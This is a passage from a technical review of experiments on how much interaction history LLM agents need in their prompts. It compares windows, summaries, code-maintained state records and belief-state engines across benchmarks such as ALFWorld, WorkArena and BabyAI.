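If the value of history depended on observability, only Fetch Reach should benefit. If it depended on whether the agent knows how its actions work, Matchstick Rotation should benefit too, because earlier moves reveal the hidden scale of the commands. GPT-5's improvement in Matchstick Rotation fits only the second prediction. The decline in Sliding Block is consistent with both, but neither predicts Gemini's improvement in Maze 2D. Whether the agent knows the dynamics therefore predicts the results slightly better than observability does, but only because of one model's result in one task.

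The choice of tasks also limits the comparison. The only partially observable task has unknown dynamics as well, so either property could explain a benefit there. Adding Maze 3D, which is partially observable with known dynamics, would help separate the two. Chance could also affect the results, since a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points with the main evaluation's 70 episodes per task.

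Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why a short history might help even in Maze 2D. *VisGym* normally describes the result of each action in words, such as when a move hits a wall. When the researchers removed these messages from four tasks, including Maze 2D and Sliding Block, every model's average score fell. The models had trouble telling from the pictures alone whether a move had worked. A short history keeps recent messages about failed moves in the prompt.

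### Tasks from rodent experiments

The steepest decline is on the nine text-based rodent tasks in *CheeseBench*. Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded in 57.0% of trials with one past step in the prompt, 46.7% with three, 31.1% with five and 26.7% with ten.

These tasks have features of both fully and partially observable problems. The agent sees a map of the whole apparatus but has to learn the goal and what earns a reward from experience. In the radial arm maze, it also has to remember which arms it has visited. In theory, some memory should therefore help. But the agent could write up to 500 characters of notes in every condition, so the experiment measures what the raw past steps add to those notes. Its author suggests that the model made better use of its notes when the prompt included only one past step.

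Each condition had 15 trials in each of the nine environments, or 135 in total. If the trials were independent, the 30-point difference between one step and ten would have a margin of error of about 11 points and would be hard to attribute to chance. But an agent that finds the goal early can keep succeeding, so trials within an environment are probably not independent.

The study's other tests better show how noisy the scores are. The default setup used five past steps, up to eight actions per reply and the standard prompt. It scored 31.1% in the test of history length, 46.7% in the test of prompts and 45.9% in the test of actions per reply. If 46.7% is more typical, three and five past steps did equally well, and scores no longer fall steadily as history grows. Ten steps still look worse than one, but this is weak evidence about a single small model.

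*CheeseBench* also tested stronger models, but only with a history of five steps. In the radial arm maze, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all its trials, while the best open-weight model succeeded in 10%. Any difficulty that 7-billion-parameter models have in using history may therefore not apply to larger systems.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer experiments test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models, mostly on tasks with hidden state. Several compare different forms of history instead of different lengths.

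*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped for a hidden reason. The agent could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a fix. Normally, its prompt contained only the latest result and its notes from the previous turn. In a second condition, the prompt contained the full conversation. The table gives the percentage of 54 systems that each model fixed.

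| Model | Latest result and notes | Full conversation | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 65 | +15 (4 to 26) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50 | 52 | +2 (−11 to 15) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 52 | +13 (6 to 22) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33 | 26 | −7 (−20 to 6) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 33 | +19 (4 to 33) |

Three of the five models clearly did better in this comparison, but repeat runs give reason for caution. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol again in the normal condition, its score fell from 50% to 35%. This difference would usually count as statistically significant (p = 0.039), even though the setup had not changed. GPT-6 Astra's repeat runs in the normal condition scored 59% and 50%, both below the 65% it reached with the full conversation.

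A larger experiment on desktop tasks found a consistent benefit from keeping more text. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 55 OSWorld benchmark tasks. With only the current screenshot in the prompt, they compared the full text of earlier turns with short descriptions of the agent's earlier actions. All eight models scored lower with the short descriptions, by 6.7 to 24.5 points out of 100. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, lost 11.5 points. Each model's average covers 18 matched pairs of setups, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than in a single comparison. A list of past actions was a poor substitute for the full text, though this comparison doesn't establish how many past turns the agents needed.

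*Bayesian Language Decision* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest recent test of window length. It used a different kind of model, called a decision model, which assigns a probability to each available action without writing out any reasoning. The agent takes the most probable action, so without history it can get stuck in the same way as the small models in *ORAK*. In one household task, an agent without history kept checking its inventory and the same safe until it had used up all 50 actions.

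Huang and colleagues compared how two of these models performed with no history and with the last four steps. BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent sees only nearby cells, while Baba Is AI is a puzzle game in which the player sees the whole board.

| Model | BabyAI, 125 tasks | MiniHack, 40 tasks | Baba Is AI, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 10.4% → 46.4% | 7.5% → 7.5% | 12.0% → 17.5% |
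| d3 | 3.2% → 44.0% | 5.0% → 12.5% | 32.5% → 38.0% |

History made a very large difference in BabyAI and at most a small one in Baba Is AI, where a gain of 5.5 points could be due to chance. This is roughly what we would expect from how much of each environment the agent can observe. In MiniHack, a set of short dungeon games, agents succeeded only two to five times in each condition, so those results are weak evidence either way.

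In a separate experiment, d3 played BabyAI while a planning model occasionally gave it a goal. It succeeded in 13.6% of tasks with a window of zero steps, 54.4% with four, 60.0% with eight and 59.2% with twelve. The first four steps clearly help, but the differences between four, eight and twelve are within the margin of error. The planner always saw the last four steps, so even with a window of zero, d3 received some indirect information about the past.

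### How many screenshots to keep

Experiments that varied the number of past screenshots are smaller. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in scientific software, tested Claude Opus 5 on 23 tasks in a program for analysing tissue images. The average score rose from 35.2% with one screenshot to 44.1% with five and 57.0% with ten, then fell with fifteen. The average episode shortened from 52 steps with one screenshot to 22 with ten, because the agent could see its earlier actions and stopped repeating them, and because it gave up sooner on tasks it couldn't solve. The study ran each setting once, and none of the differences from the default of five screenshots was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

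*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports a similar peak on 93 tasks that involve several applications. The agent earned 83 of 93 points with three screenshots, 77 with only the latest one and 78 with all of them. These are also single runs, and with so few tasks a gap of five or six points could easily be chance. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compared zero, one and four past steps for agents that run on the user's own machine. Without history, the agents often got stuck in loops. One step brought most of the improvement and four brought some more, but the gains then levelled off.

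A robot experiment found the opposite pattern. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), the agent completed 15 of 18 tasks with no past images, 14 with one or two, and 11 or 12 with the longest histories. Past images show where things used to be, which may mislead the agent. But the difference between 15 and 11 successes is well within the margin of error. The agent also kept its recent text history, a record of its progress and a way to retrieve older information, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding old images to an agent that already has other kinds of memory.

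### Stronger models and more reasoning

More reasoning seems to reduce the benefit of history in tasks where the current observation shows most of what the agent needs. In the WorkArena experiment, Enomoto and colleagues ran four models with a little reasoning and with a lot. Including four past pages raised success by an average of 5.7 points with little reasoning and 2.1 points with a lot. The gain was smaller with more reasoning for all four models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for much of the average difference. An agent that reasons at length may notice from the current page that its last click failed, so it needs a record of the click less.

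However, reasoning can't recover a fact that the prompt doesn't contain, so strong models still benefit from history when the state is hidden. GPT-6 Astra gained from longer records in both *ACED* and the desktop experiment. In *TIDE*, the models that gained most from history in ALFWorld were among the strongest. Of the four models Rahmani and colleagues tested on imitating a hidden program, GPT-5 had both the best results and the largest gain. A stronger model can do more with the same record, but it doesn't always gain more. In *ACED*, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 didn't clearly gain, while the much weaker Qwen3.8-27B did.

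The WorkArena study's best comparison for measuring the harm from longer prompts involves two representations of the current page. Replacing the accessibility tree with the page's full HTML raised GPT-5.1's average prompt from 6,720 to 56,653 tokens, but it also added layout information.

| Model | Change with little reasoning | Change with a lot of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +8.8 | +17.5 |
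| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +6.0 | +11.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −8.8 | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −1.8 | −18.8 |

The stronger models did better with the longer HTML pages, especially when they reasoned more, while the weaker ones did worse even with extra reasoning. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b more often tried to use page elements that didn't exist. Yet the same weak models did slightly better with nine past pages in the compact format, which also made their prompts several times longer. Length alone therefore doesn't determine whether extra text does harm. Past pages in a familiar format may be easier to use than one very long page of code.

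For GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, adding HTML raised the score by 17.5 points, while adding nine past pages raised it by only 3.0. A builder with room for 50,000 more tokens might therefore gain more from describing the current page in more detail than from including more past pages.

*OSWorld-Science* allows a rough comparison between longer history and more reasoning as ways to improve an agent. With five screenshots and medium reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.1%. Raising the effort to maximum increased the score to 59.7%, while showing ten screenshots at medium effort increased it to 57.0%. The maximum-effort run used about 59,000 output tokens per task, and the ten-screenshot run used about 11,000. The researchers didn't test the two changes together, so it isn't clear whether a model that reasons more would still need the extra screenshots.

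Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the theory directly in *LUMINA*. They built three simple games, including a grid with holes, in which a program can compute the exact state at every step. The program could tell the model this state and delete the history. It could also suggest the next part of an optimal plan. The suggestions helped consistently, but the value of providing the state and deleting the history depended on the game and the model.

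More reasoning appears to shrink the benefit of history when history mainly prevents repetition, but not when it supplies missing facts. Long prompts also seem to reduce stronger models' performance less, although the evidence for this comes mostly from experiments that didn't vary history. None of the late-2026 experiments varied the history window of a leading reasoning model in a fully observable task, where the rule predicts that history is useless or harmful.

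### Predictions and results

When the state is hidden, the rule usually predicts correctly whether more history helps or hurts. The main exception, the robot experiment, left other forms of memory in place. The rule is less accurate when the state is visible, where history often helps. It doesn't predict the best window length in either case.

| Experiment | Observability | Predicted effect of history | Observed effect | Strength of the evidence |
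|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TIDE*, ALFWorld and WebShop | Partial | Gain | Gain in all 34 comparisons | Strong |
| WorkArena L1, Enomoto and colleagues | Partial, but much is visible | Gain | +3.8 points on average with four pages | Good for the average, weak for single models |
| BabyAI, Huang and colleagues | Partial | Gain | +36 and +41 points with four steps | Strong, but only for decision models |
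| Repairing systems, Chen and colleagues | Partial | Gain | From −7 to +19 points | Moderate; identical runs differ by up to 15 points |
| Desktop tasks, Zhao and colleagues | Partial | Gain | Full text beat short descriptions for all eight models | Strong, but not a test of window length |
| Tissue images, *OSWorld-Science* | Partial | Gain | +22 points from one screenshot to ten, then a drop | Weak; 23 tasks, single runs |
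| Robot tasks, *Robo-Harness K1* | Partial | Gain | Fewer successes with more images | Weak; 18 tasks, other memory kept |
| Rodent tasks, *CheeseBench* | Mixed, with unknown goals | Some gain | −30 points from one step to ten | Weak; one small model, notes kept |
| *TIDE*, FrozenLake | Full | None or loss | Close to zero for most models | Moderate |
| *TIDE*, BlocksWorld and Sudoku | Full | None or loss | Gain for 15 of 17 models in each | Good |
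| 2048 | Full | None or loss | Large gain for three weak models, almost none for three reasoning models | Moderate; three runs each |
| Baba Is AI, Huang and colleagues | Full | None or loss | +5.5 points for both models | Weak; could be chance |
| Maze 2D and Sliding Block, Wang and colleagues | Full | None or loss | Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in one and got worse in the other | Weak |
| Matchstick Rotation, Wang and colleagues | Full, with unknown dynamics | None or loss from observability alone; gain if dynamics count | GPT-5 improved | Weak; one model |

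## Choosing what to keep from the past

An agent that needs information from its past rarely needs all of it. A window keeps only the most recent steps and drops older ones regardless of what they contain. A developer can instead keep one kind of information from every step, have a model summarize the history, or write a program that extracts the facts the agent will need. These methods differ in how long the resulting history is, how much compute they use, and what information they lose.

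### Six steps of a search

Suppose an agent has to put a mug on the desk in a text-based household environment like ALFWorld. The task description lists the desk and six places where the mug might be: a countertop, two cabinets, a drawer, a shelf and a sink. The agent has taken six steps.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop | On the countertop, you see a knife and a plate. |
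| 2 | go to cabinet 1 | Cabinet 1 is closed. |
| 3 | open cabinet 1 | In cabinet 1, you see a bowl. |
| 4 | go to drawer | The drawer is closed. |
| 5 | open drawer | The drawer is locked. |
| 6 | go to shelf | On the shelf, you see nothing. |

The agent should now look in cabinet 2 or the sink. The next table shows the text each option would add to the seventh prompt. The word counts exclude the task description and the latest observation because every prompt contains them.

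| What the builder keeps | Carried-over text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | (none) | 0 |
| Actions and failures | go to countertop; go to cabinet 1; open cabinet 1; go to drawer; open drawer (failed); go to shelf | 19 |
| Last two steps | open drawer: The drawer is locked; go to shelf | 9 |
| Written summary | Searched countertop, cabinet 1 and shelf without finding a mug. The drawer is locked. | 14 |
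| State record | at: shelf; holding: nothing; searched: countertop, cabinet 1, shelf; locked: drawer; not searched: cabinet 2, sink; phase: search | 18 |
| Belief state | at: shelf; holding: nothing; locked: drawer; mug: 1/3 in cabinet 2, 1/3 in drawer, 1/3 in sink | 17 |
| Full history | all six actions and the first five observations | 47 |

With only the current observation, the agent can't tell that it has searched anywhere except the shelf. The two-step window adds the locked drawer, but the agent may still go back to the countertop or cabinet 1. All the other records contain enough information to rule out both places.

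The lengths are close after six steps but soon diverge. At the same rate, after sixty steps the full history would take about 470 words and the actions alone about 190. The state record and the belief state can't grow much, because the house has a limited number of places, and a summary stays within the limit the builder sets.

### Actions alone and short windows

Keeping only the current observation adds no overhead. It suits tasks where the observation shows the whole state and the agent knows the rules. Its failures are easy to spot in a log, because the agent tends to repeat an action whenever it reads the same text again.

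A list of actions and failures adds about three words per step. It suits puzzles with a visible state, where the main risk is repeating an invalid move. The list shows where the agent went but not what it found. The omission is harmless in the example because the agent would have picked up a mug if it had seen one. But if the task also called for a plate, the agent would have to search again for one it had already seen. The desktop agents that Zhao and colleagues tested probably lost such details when they had only short descriptions of their past actions.

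A window suits tasks where the useful information is recent, such as filling in a form one field at a time. It needs no extra model calls, and a builder can shorten it by storing only what changed on each page. When the window is too short, the agent returns to places it searched just before the window began.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, measured how much a short window can reduce an agent's success. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 254 tasks from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The agent succeeded 80.2% of the time with its full history and 71.9% with a window. For each type of task, they set the window's length to match that of a compact state record they were also testing. In simple tasks like the search for the mug, the window was two steps long, and success fell from 99% to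 70%. In tasks that involve heating an object, it was six steps long, and success still fell from 78% to 61%. A window of five steps, where *TIDE* reported a plateau, is therefore not a safe default, even for household tasks.

### Summaries written by the model

A summary suits tasks where the important facts fit into a sentence or two but appear in too many forms for a program to extract. It requires extra model calls. When a summary is wrong or incomplete, the agent still acts on it confidently, so a builder should log the summaries and compare them with the true state.

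Wong and colleagues tested short rolling summaries on eight open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. After every step, the model read its full history and its previous summary, then wrote a new summary of at most 25 tokens. This summary replaced the history in the prompt for the next action. That prompt became shorter, but the system processed more text overall because the model still read the full history to write each summary.

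The table gives each model's average score with the full history and with summaries, where 1 means a completed task. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Model | Tower of Hanoi | Messenger |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.16 → 0.08 | 0.24 → 0.14* |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.00 → 0.14 | 0.26 → 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.08 → 0.39* | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 → 0.25* | 0.20 → 0.35* |
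| Phi4-14B | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.34 → 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.46 → 0.70* | 0.53 → 1.00* |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 → 0.98* | 0.09 → 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 → 1.00 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

Summaries helped seven of the eight models in the Tower of Hanoi, where one sentence can describe the whole state. In Messenger, four models improved and four got worse. A good summary there has to include the distance to each object, but some only listed the objects nearby.

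In BabyAI, Wong and colleagues tested four models on five tasks. With summaries, scores rose in nine of the 20 model-task combinations, fell in two and stayed the same in nine, often because the model failed either way. None of these changes was statistically significant. Some weaker models wrote that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, then stopped too early.

The size of the gains in the Tower of Hanoi is also uncertain. When three models played it again in a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.15 with its full history instead of 0.03, and its gain from summaries fell from 0.22 to 0.08. The perfect score for DeepSeek-R1-14B in Messenger should be treated with caution, because its printed standard deviation is 0.17, which is impossible for an average of 1.00 on a scale that ends at 1.

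That test also included correct statements of the disks' arrangement. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.27 with the correct statements and 0.23 with its own summaries, and DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.57 and 0.49, respectively. Both models' summaries had therefore probably lost or distorted some information.

*TIDE* reports much worse results for summaries. It tested four models with 4 to 9 billion parameters in its five environments. Summaries lowered the AUV in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and environment and raised it by 0.1 in the other. The table averages the results of the four models and also includes their results without any history.

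| Environment | Full history | Summary | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 19.0 | 12.5 | 16.6 |
| FrozenLake | 16.6 | 13.4 | 17.4 |
| Sudoku | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| ALFWorld | 20.1 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| WebShop | 9.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 |

In ALFWorld and WebShop, where the observation hides part of the state, a summary was much better than no history but clearly worse than the full history. In the three puzzles with a visible state, the models did worse with a summary than with no history in 11 of 12 combinations, although many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

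Model size alone can't explain why the two studies disagree, because both tested Llama 3.1 8B. The model did better with summaries in the Tower of Hanoi but worse with them in BlocksWorld, a similar puzzle. The procedures differ in at least two ways that could explain the disagreement.

First, the full history in *TIDE* includes the agent's reasoning at each step, while Wong and colleagues' contains only observations, actions and rewards. Replacing the history with a summary therefore discards more in *TIDE*. Second, Wong and colleagues' summariser could reread the original steps every time, so it could correct earlier mistakes. *TIDE* describes its procedure in one sentence, as the agent summarising its trajectory and reasoning, and does not specify a length limit or whether the agent could reread the original steps. If each summary came only from the previous one, mistakes would carry over.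 Running Llama 3.1 8B on one puzzle with both procedures, and with and without the earlier reasoning, would show which difference matters.

Summaries can also hurt larger models' performance. Chittepu and colleagues tested a common design in which a model summarizes everything except the latest turn once the history passes a certain length. GPT-5.6 Luna solved fewer tasks with these summaries than with the full history in eight of ten task types, and the same number in the other two. Each comparison is a single run on 12 to 47 tasks, but none favored the summaries. When the full history fits comfortably in the prompt, there is little reason to expect a summary to do better unless one sentence can describe the whole state.

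### Keeping the details within reach

A summary does less damage if the agent can look up what the summary left out. In Hu and colleagues' HiAgent method, the model sets a subgoal, such as loosening the nuts on a wheel, and keeps every step in its prompt while it works on that subgoal. When it judges the subgoal finished, a second model call replaces those steps with one line that gives the outcome and whether the agent met the subgoal. The model can later retrieve the original steps.

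With GPT-4 Turbo, this method raised the average success rate over five long tasks from 21% to 42% and shortened the prompt text by 35%. The gains were largest in a simulation of changing a tyre, a task that divides naturally into subgoals. In a task about carrying objects between rooms, the success rate stayed at 50%.

Hu and colleagues took the method apart on the tyre task.

| Version | Tasks solved |
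|---|---|
| Ordinary full history | 10% |
| Subgoals, with every step still in the prompt | 40% |
| HiAgent | 60% |
| HiAgent without looking up old steps | 50% |
| HiAgent with the last observation in place of each summary | 30% |

Most of the improvement came from setting subgoals, a form of planning. Hiding the old steps added another 20 percentage points. But the reported percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests a test of ten problems, so the 20 points may represent only two problems. The method also depends on the model detecting when it has finished a subgoal, so a builder should check for subgoals that the agent marked as complete too early.

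*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that improve a program over many attempts. A model writes a program, an evaluator scores it, and the model tries again. After each attempt, the model rewrites a short notebook about the approaches it has tried and what it learned. The latest attempt is always in the prompt, but the complete log of programs and scores stays outside it. Before the next attempt, the model can query this log up to five times, asking for a list of all scores, the code of one attempt or the evaluator's comments on it.

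They compared this design with several alternatives on nine tasks, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and 30 attempts per task. A method would score 1 if, on every task, it matched the best result from any of the methods.

| What the model has | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook and log | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| Log, but no lasting notebook | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.949 | $0.315 |
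| Notebook and the best attempt so far | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Notebook, but no log | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| No memory, independent attempts | 0.873 | $0.118 |

Being able to look up the exact record mattered more than keeping a notebook. Compared with having the full history, the model did better when it could look things up but had no lasting notes, and worse when it had notes but couldn't look anything up. This ranking is tentative because it rests on only nine tasks, but one geometry problem shows why the log can be useful. The model found a good program on attempt 33 and failed to improve on it for 43 attempts. On attempt 77, it retrieved the old code, which a short window would have lost long before, changed how the program searched for a solution, and set a new best score.

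The log suits tasks where each attempt produces a lot of text but only a little of it will matter later. After 50 attempts on programming problems, the log averaged 543 kilobytes, compared with 4.9 for the notebook. The log fails when the agent doesn't realise it needs something from it, so a builder should check whether the agent ever requests anything.

Summarizing the history may save less money than the reduction in length suggests. Many providers charge less for text that also began the previous prompt, because they can reuse the earlier computation. At the DeepSeek rates that Yuan and colleagues used, 10,000 such tokens cost as much as 200 new ones. A history that only grows at the end can get this discount, but if a summary changes at every step, the provider has to process it and everything after it again.

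### State records kept by code

A program can maintain the record without extra model calls, and it applies the same rules every time. Programs suit tasks that recur often and produce text in a predictable format. It is hard to know which facts to keep, so Chittepu and colleagues had a language model search for programs that keep the right ones.

Each program φ computes a new record from the old record, the latest observation and the last action:

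sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

The initial record, s₀, is empty. The agent chooses its next action from the task description and the current record, sₜ. Since the program never rereads old steps, any fact it drops is lost for the rest of the episode.

Instead of checking what the record can predict, Chittepu and colleagues test whether the same agent succeeds about as often with the record as with its full history. They relate this test to a stricter one, in which the agent would also have to act in the same way. Let J be the success rate, and let dₜ be the distance between the agent's action probabilities at step t with the full history and with the record, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

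J(full history) − J(record) ≤ Σₜ E[dₜ]

If the probabilities differ by at most 0.01 at each of 30 steps, success can fall by at most 30 percentage points. But similar success doesn't require similar probabilities, since an agent with a record might search the house in a different order and succeed just as often. Requiring only similar success therefore allows shorter records.

The search starts from a simple program that accumulates past steps, then repeats the following cycle:

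1. The search procedure picks one or two existing programs, favouring those with high scores. The score is the success rate minus a penalty for length, so that 100 extra tokens cost as much as five percentage points of success.
2. A language model compares the agent's runs under those programs with its runs under the full history and works out what information was missing.
3. The model edits the program, or combines the two.
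4. The agent attempts the training tasks with the new program. If its success rate falls more than a tenth below the rate with full history, or the prompt is no shorter than with the starting program, the model gets up to three chances to repair the program.
5. The best version joins a pool of up to eight programs.

GPT-5.6 Luna served as the agent, the critic and the programmer. The researchers ran ten cycles for each type of ALFWorld task and five for each type of ScienceWorld task. The model's first program met both requirements for only two of the ten task types, so a builder who asks a model for such a program only once shouldn't expect it to work.

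The next table gives the success rates on new tasks, averaged over three runs, and the change in prompt length compared with the full history.

| Type of task | Full history | Program | Window of similar length | Prompt length with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 99.3% | 95.7% | 70.2% | −71% |
| Look at an object in light | 98.2% | 100% | 94.7% | −17% |
| Clean and place | 69.6% | 73.2% | 70.3% | −53% |
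| Heat and place | 77.8% | 85.2% | 60.5% | −69% |
| Cool and place | 74.5% | 72.5% | 60.8% | −70% |
| Place two objects | 92.0% | 88.5% | 90.8% | −7% |
| Lifespan | 86.1% | 91.7% | 88.9% | −48% |
| Forces | 63.9% | 69.4% | 69.4% | +5% |
| Classification | 43.8% | 45.8% | 41.7% | −57% |
| Genetics | 69.4% | 86.1% | 86.1% | −38% |
| *All 254 tasks* | 80.2% | 81.9% | 71.9% | |

Overall, the agent did 1.7 percentage points better with the programs than with its full history (95% interval −1.8 to +5.3). The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't show that the programs improve performance. But it excludes an average loss of more than 1.8 points, which is good enough for a builder who decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 3 points. The programs also beat the windows by 10.0 points (5.9 to 13.9).

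Results for some types of task may differ from the average. For example, the agent may have lost a few points in simple pick-and-place tasks. The interval is also calculated as if the ten programs were fixed, but the researchers ran one search for each type of task, and another search might have found better or worse programs.

For two task types, placing two objects and Forces, the search found nothing much shorter than the history. Both programs store the last 40 steps. Forces episodes end after 40 steps, so the Forces program gives the agent the same content as the full history. Even so, the three runs with full history succeeded 42%, 92% and 58% of the time, which shows how much results can vary on a set of 12 tasks.

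### What one program keeps

The program for pick-and-place tasks has 278 lines and up to 11 fields, including the agent's location, the target object and its destination, what the agent is holding, the places it has searched, those it has yet to search, and the current phase of the task.

The program updates these fields by looking for set phrases. When an observation contains "you arrive at", the program stores the new location. When an observation has the form "On the shelf, you see…", it marks the shelf as searched and checks whether the target is listed. If it is and the agent's hands are empty, the program stores the location, changes the phase from "search" to "pickup" and deletes the list of places still to search, which the agent no longer needs.

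This makes the program sensitive to wording. The pattern requires "on the" or "in the" before the name of a place, so it would match "On the shelf, you see nothing" but not "In cabinet 1, you see a bowl". Unless another rule matched that sentence, cabinet 1 would stay on the list of places to search. A builder can detect such failures by checking for fields that stop changing or contradict the latest observation.

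Chittepu and colleagues tested which fields the agent relied on by hiding one group at a time from it while the program kept updating the full record.

| Hidden fields | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Progress through the task | −36.1 |
| Text of recent observations | −29.3 |
| Places already searched or still to search | −29.1 |
| Objects and containers | −15.5 |
| Last action and its result | −10.0 |
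| Objects the agent is holding | −8.5 |
| Current location | −5.2 |
| Goal | +0.5 |

The goal was the only field that made no clear difference, because the task description already contains it. Progress mattered most, even though in ALFWorld the progress fields accounted for only 2.4% of the references to the record in the model's reasoning and actions. Counting references to a fact is therefore a poor way to decide whether to keep it.

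The most striking case came from tasks where the agent has to clean an object before putting it somewhere. When the researchers hid the note of which objects were already clean, success fell from 73% to 4%. The agent found and cleaned the object, then kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps, because it could no longer tell whether the mug it was holding was clean or dirty.

The search for all ten types took 5,948 episodes, plus 17.7 million tokens for writing and criticising programs. In ALFWorld, the record for pick-and-place tasks saves about 200 tokens per step, so a program would have to run for hundreds or thousands of later episodes to save as many tokens as the search used.

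The savings from using the program make up for the work of creating it sooner when episodes are longer. In a BabyAI task with up to 576 steps, using the program instead of the full history cut the average prompt from 3,967 tokens to 218, and a whole episode used 29 times fewer input tokens. The program tracks the agent's position by counting its turns and moves, and it stores where the agent last saw the target. The agent's success rate didn't differ significantly between the two methods, but 50 episodes are too few to rule out a moderate loss with the program.

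A record sufficient for one model may omit something another model needs. The ALFWorld programs worked about as well when the researchers gave them unchanged to Qwen-3.5-397B. Its success rate with the programs was 1.5 points lower than with its full history (interval −5.9 to +2.5). The researchers still recommend a new search whenever the builder changes the model.

### Explicit beliefs

A list of searched places treats every search as conclusive. Suppose the mug might be hidden behind the plate on the countertop, so that a look at the countertop misses it half the time. If all six places were equally likely at the start, the mug now has a probability of 1/7 of being on the countertop and 2/7 each of being in cabinet 2, the drawer or the sink. If the agent then finds nothing in cabinet 2 or the sink, the probability rises to 1/3 for the countertop and 2/3 for the locked drawer. If the agent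 has no key to the drawer, it should look behind the plate. An agent with the state record would have crossed the countertop off at step 1.

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) puts this calculation in a program outside the language model. The program updates the belief state at each step. The model's prompt contains this belief and a fixed description of the states, actions and rewards, but no earlier actions or observations.

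One advantage is consistency. In the tiger problem, the reports "left" and "right, left, left" lead to the same belief. A model that reads the raw reports may respond differently to the two histories, but with the engine it receives the same prompt for both. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the combined agent is a memoryless policy whose states are beliefs. Adding the raw history to the prompt would break this guarantee.

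The paper's theorem covers any policy that depends only on the belief, including bad ones, so it doesn't show that the model will choose well. For example, the paper's prompt instructs the model to pick the action with the highest expected immediate reward. In the tiger problem, this means opening a door at a lead of two reports, even in the version where the agent should wait for a lead of three.

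There is also less evidence than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes tests on the tiger problem and a simulated cyberattack, with six comparison agents, ten ablations and a replication on an open-weight model. It reports higher rewards, more accurate beliefs and more consistent decisions. According to the methods section, however, the study ran only three of the comparison agents and three of the ablations, and never tested an open-weight model. The main tests used 40 paired runs and the ablations 25, far fewer than planned, because the full design would have needed about 100,000 paid model calls.

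The engine can't run on most websites or code repositories, because nobody knows the probabilities it needs. The number of states also grows quickly. Ten objects that could each be in any of 20 places have about ten trillion possible arrangements. A builder could track each object separately if their locations were unrelated, or show the model only the most probable states.

If the agent receives an observation to which the engine assigns zero probability, the model of the environment is wrong, and the engine logs the event. Other errors are harder to detect because the resulting beliefs look reasonable. An earlier version of the program left out the step that accounts for how actions change the state. This does no harm while the agent listens for the tiger, because listening doesn't move it. But if the game restarts with a new tiger after the agent opens a door, the old belief of 0.97 would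 carry over when it should return to 0.5. A builder with a simulator can catch this error by checking whether states assigned a probability of 90% are the actual state about 90% of the time.

Explicit beliefs therefore suit problems with noisy evidence and a short list of possibilities, such as finding which of five services caused an outage. When each observation is reliable, as in the original search for the mug, the belief contains little more than the list of places left to search, and a state record does the same job with much less work.

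## Training agents that use memory

In nearly all the experiments so far, the model's weights were fixed and only its prompt changed. Training adapts the weights to whatever memory the agent receives. With enough training in a fully observable task, an agent could learn to ignore its history. But it has to learn this from a limited number of episodes, and there are usually many more histories than states.

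If a player makes only correct moves in a Sudoku puzzle with six blank cells, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible boards, because each cell is either filled or empty. The player can fill the cells in any order, so there are 1,957 possible move histories. A policy that reads only the list of moves therefore has 1,957 situations to learn, compared with 64 for a policy that reads the board, unless it learns that the order of the moves doesn't matter.

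Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, demonstrate this disadvantage with a simulated combination lock. The agent moves along ten positions. At each one, one button takes it forward and another sends it back to the start. Yuan and Xie trained one small network that received the current position and another that received the list of earlier presses, from which the position can be worked out. The first network learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while the second had not reached the end after 800,000.

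### The same games with and without hidden state

In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built ten video games, each in two versions. Both versions have the same rules, rewards, actions and image size, but one shows the whole state and the other hides part of it. In BattleShip, for example, the agent moves a cursor over a grid and fires at hidden ships. The fully observable version displays every hit and miss so far, while the partially observable version displays only the result at the cursor's cell. An agent that remembers everything it saw in the partially observable version has the same information as an agent in the fully observable one.

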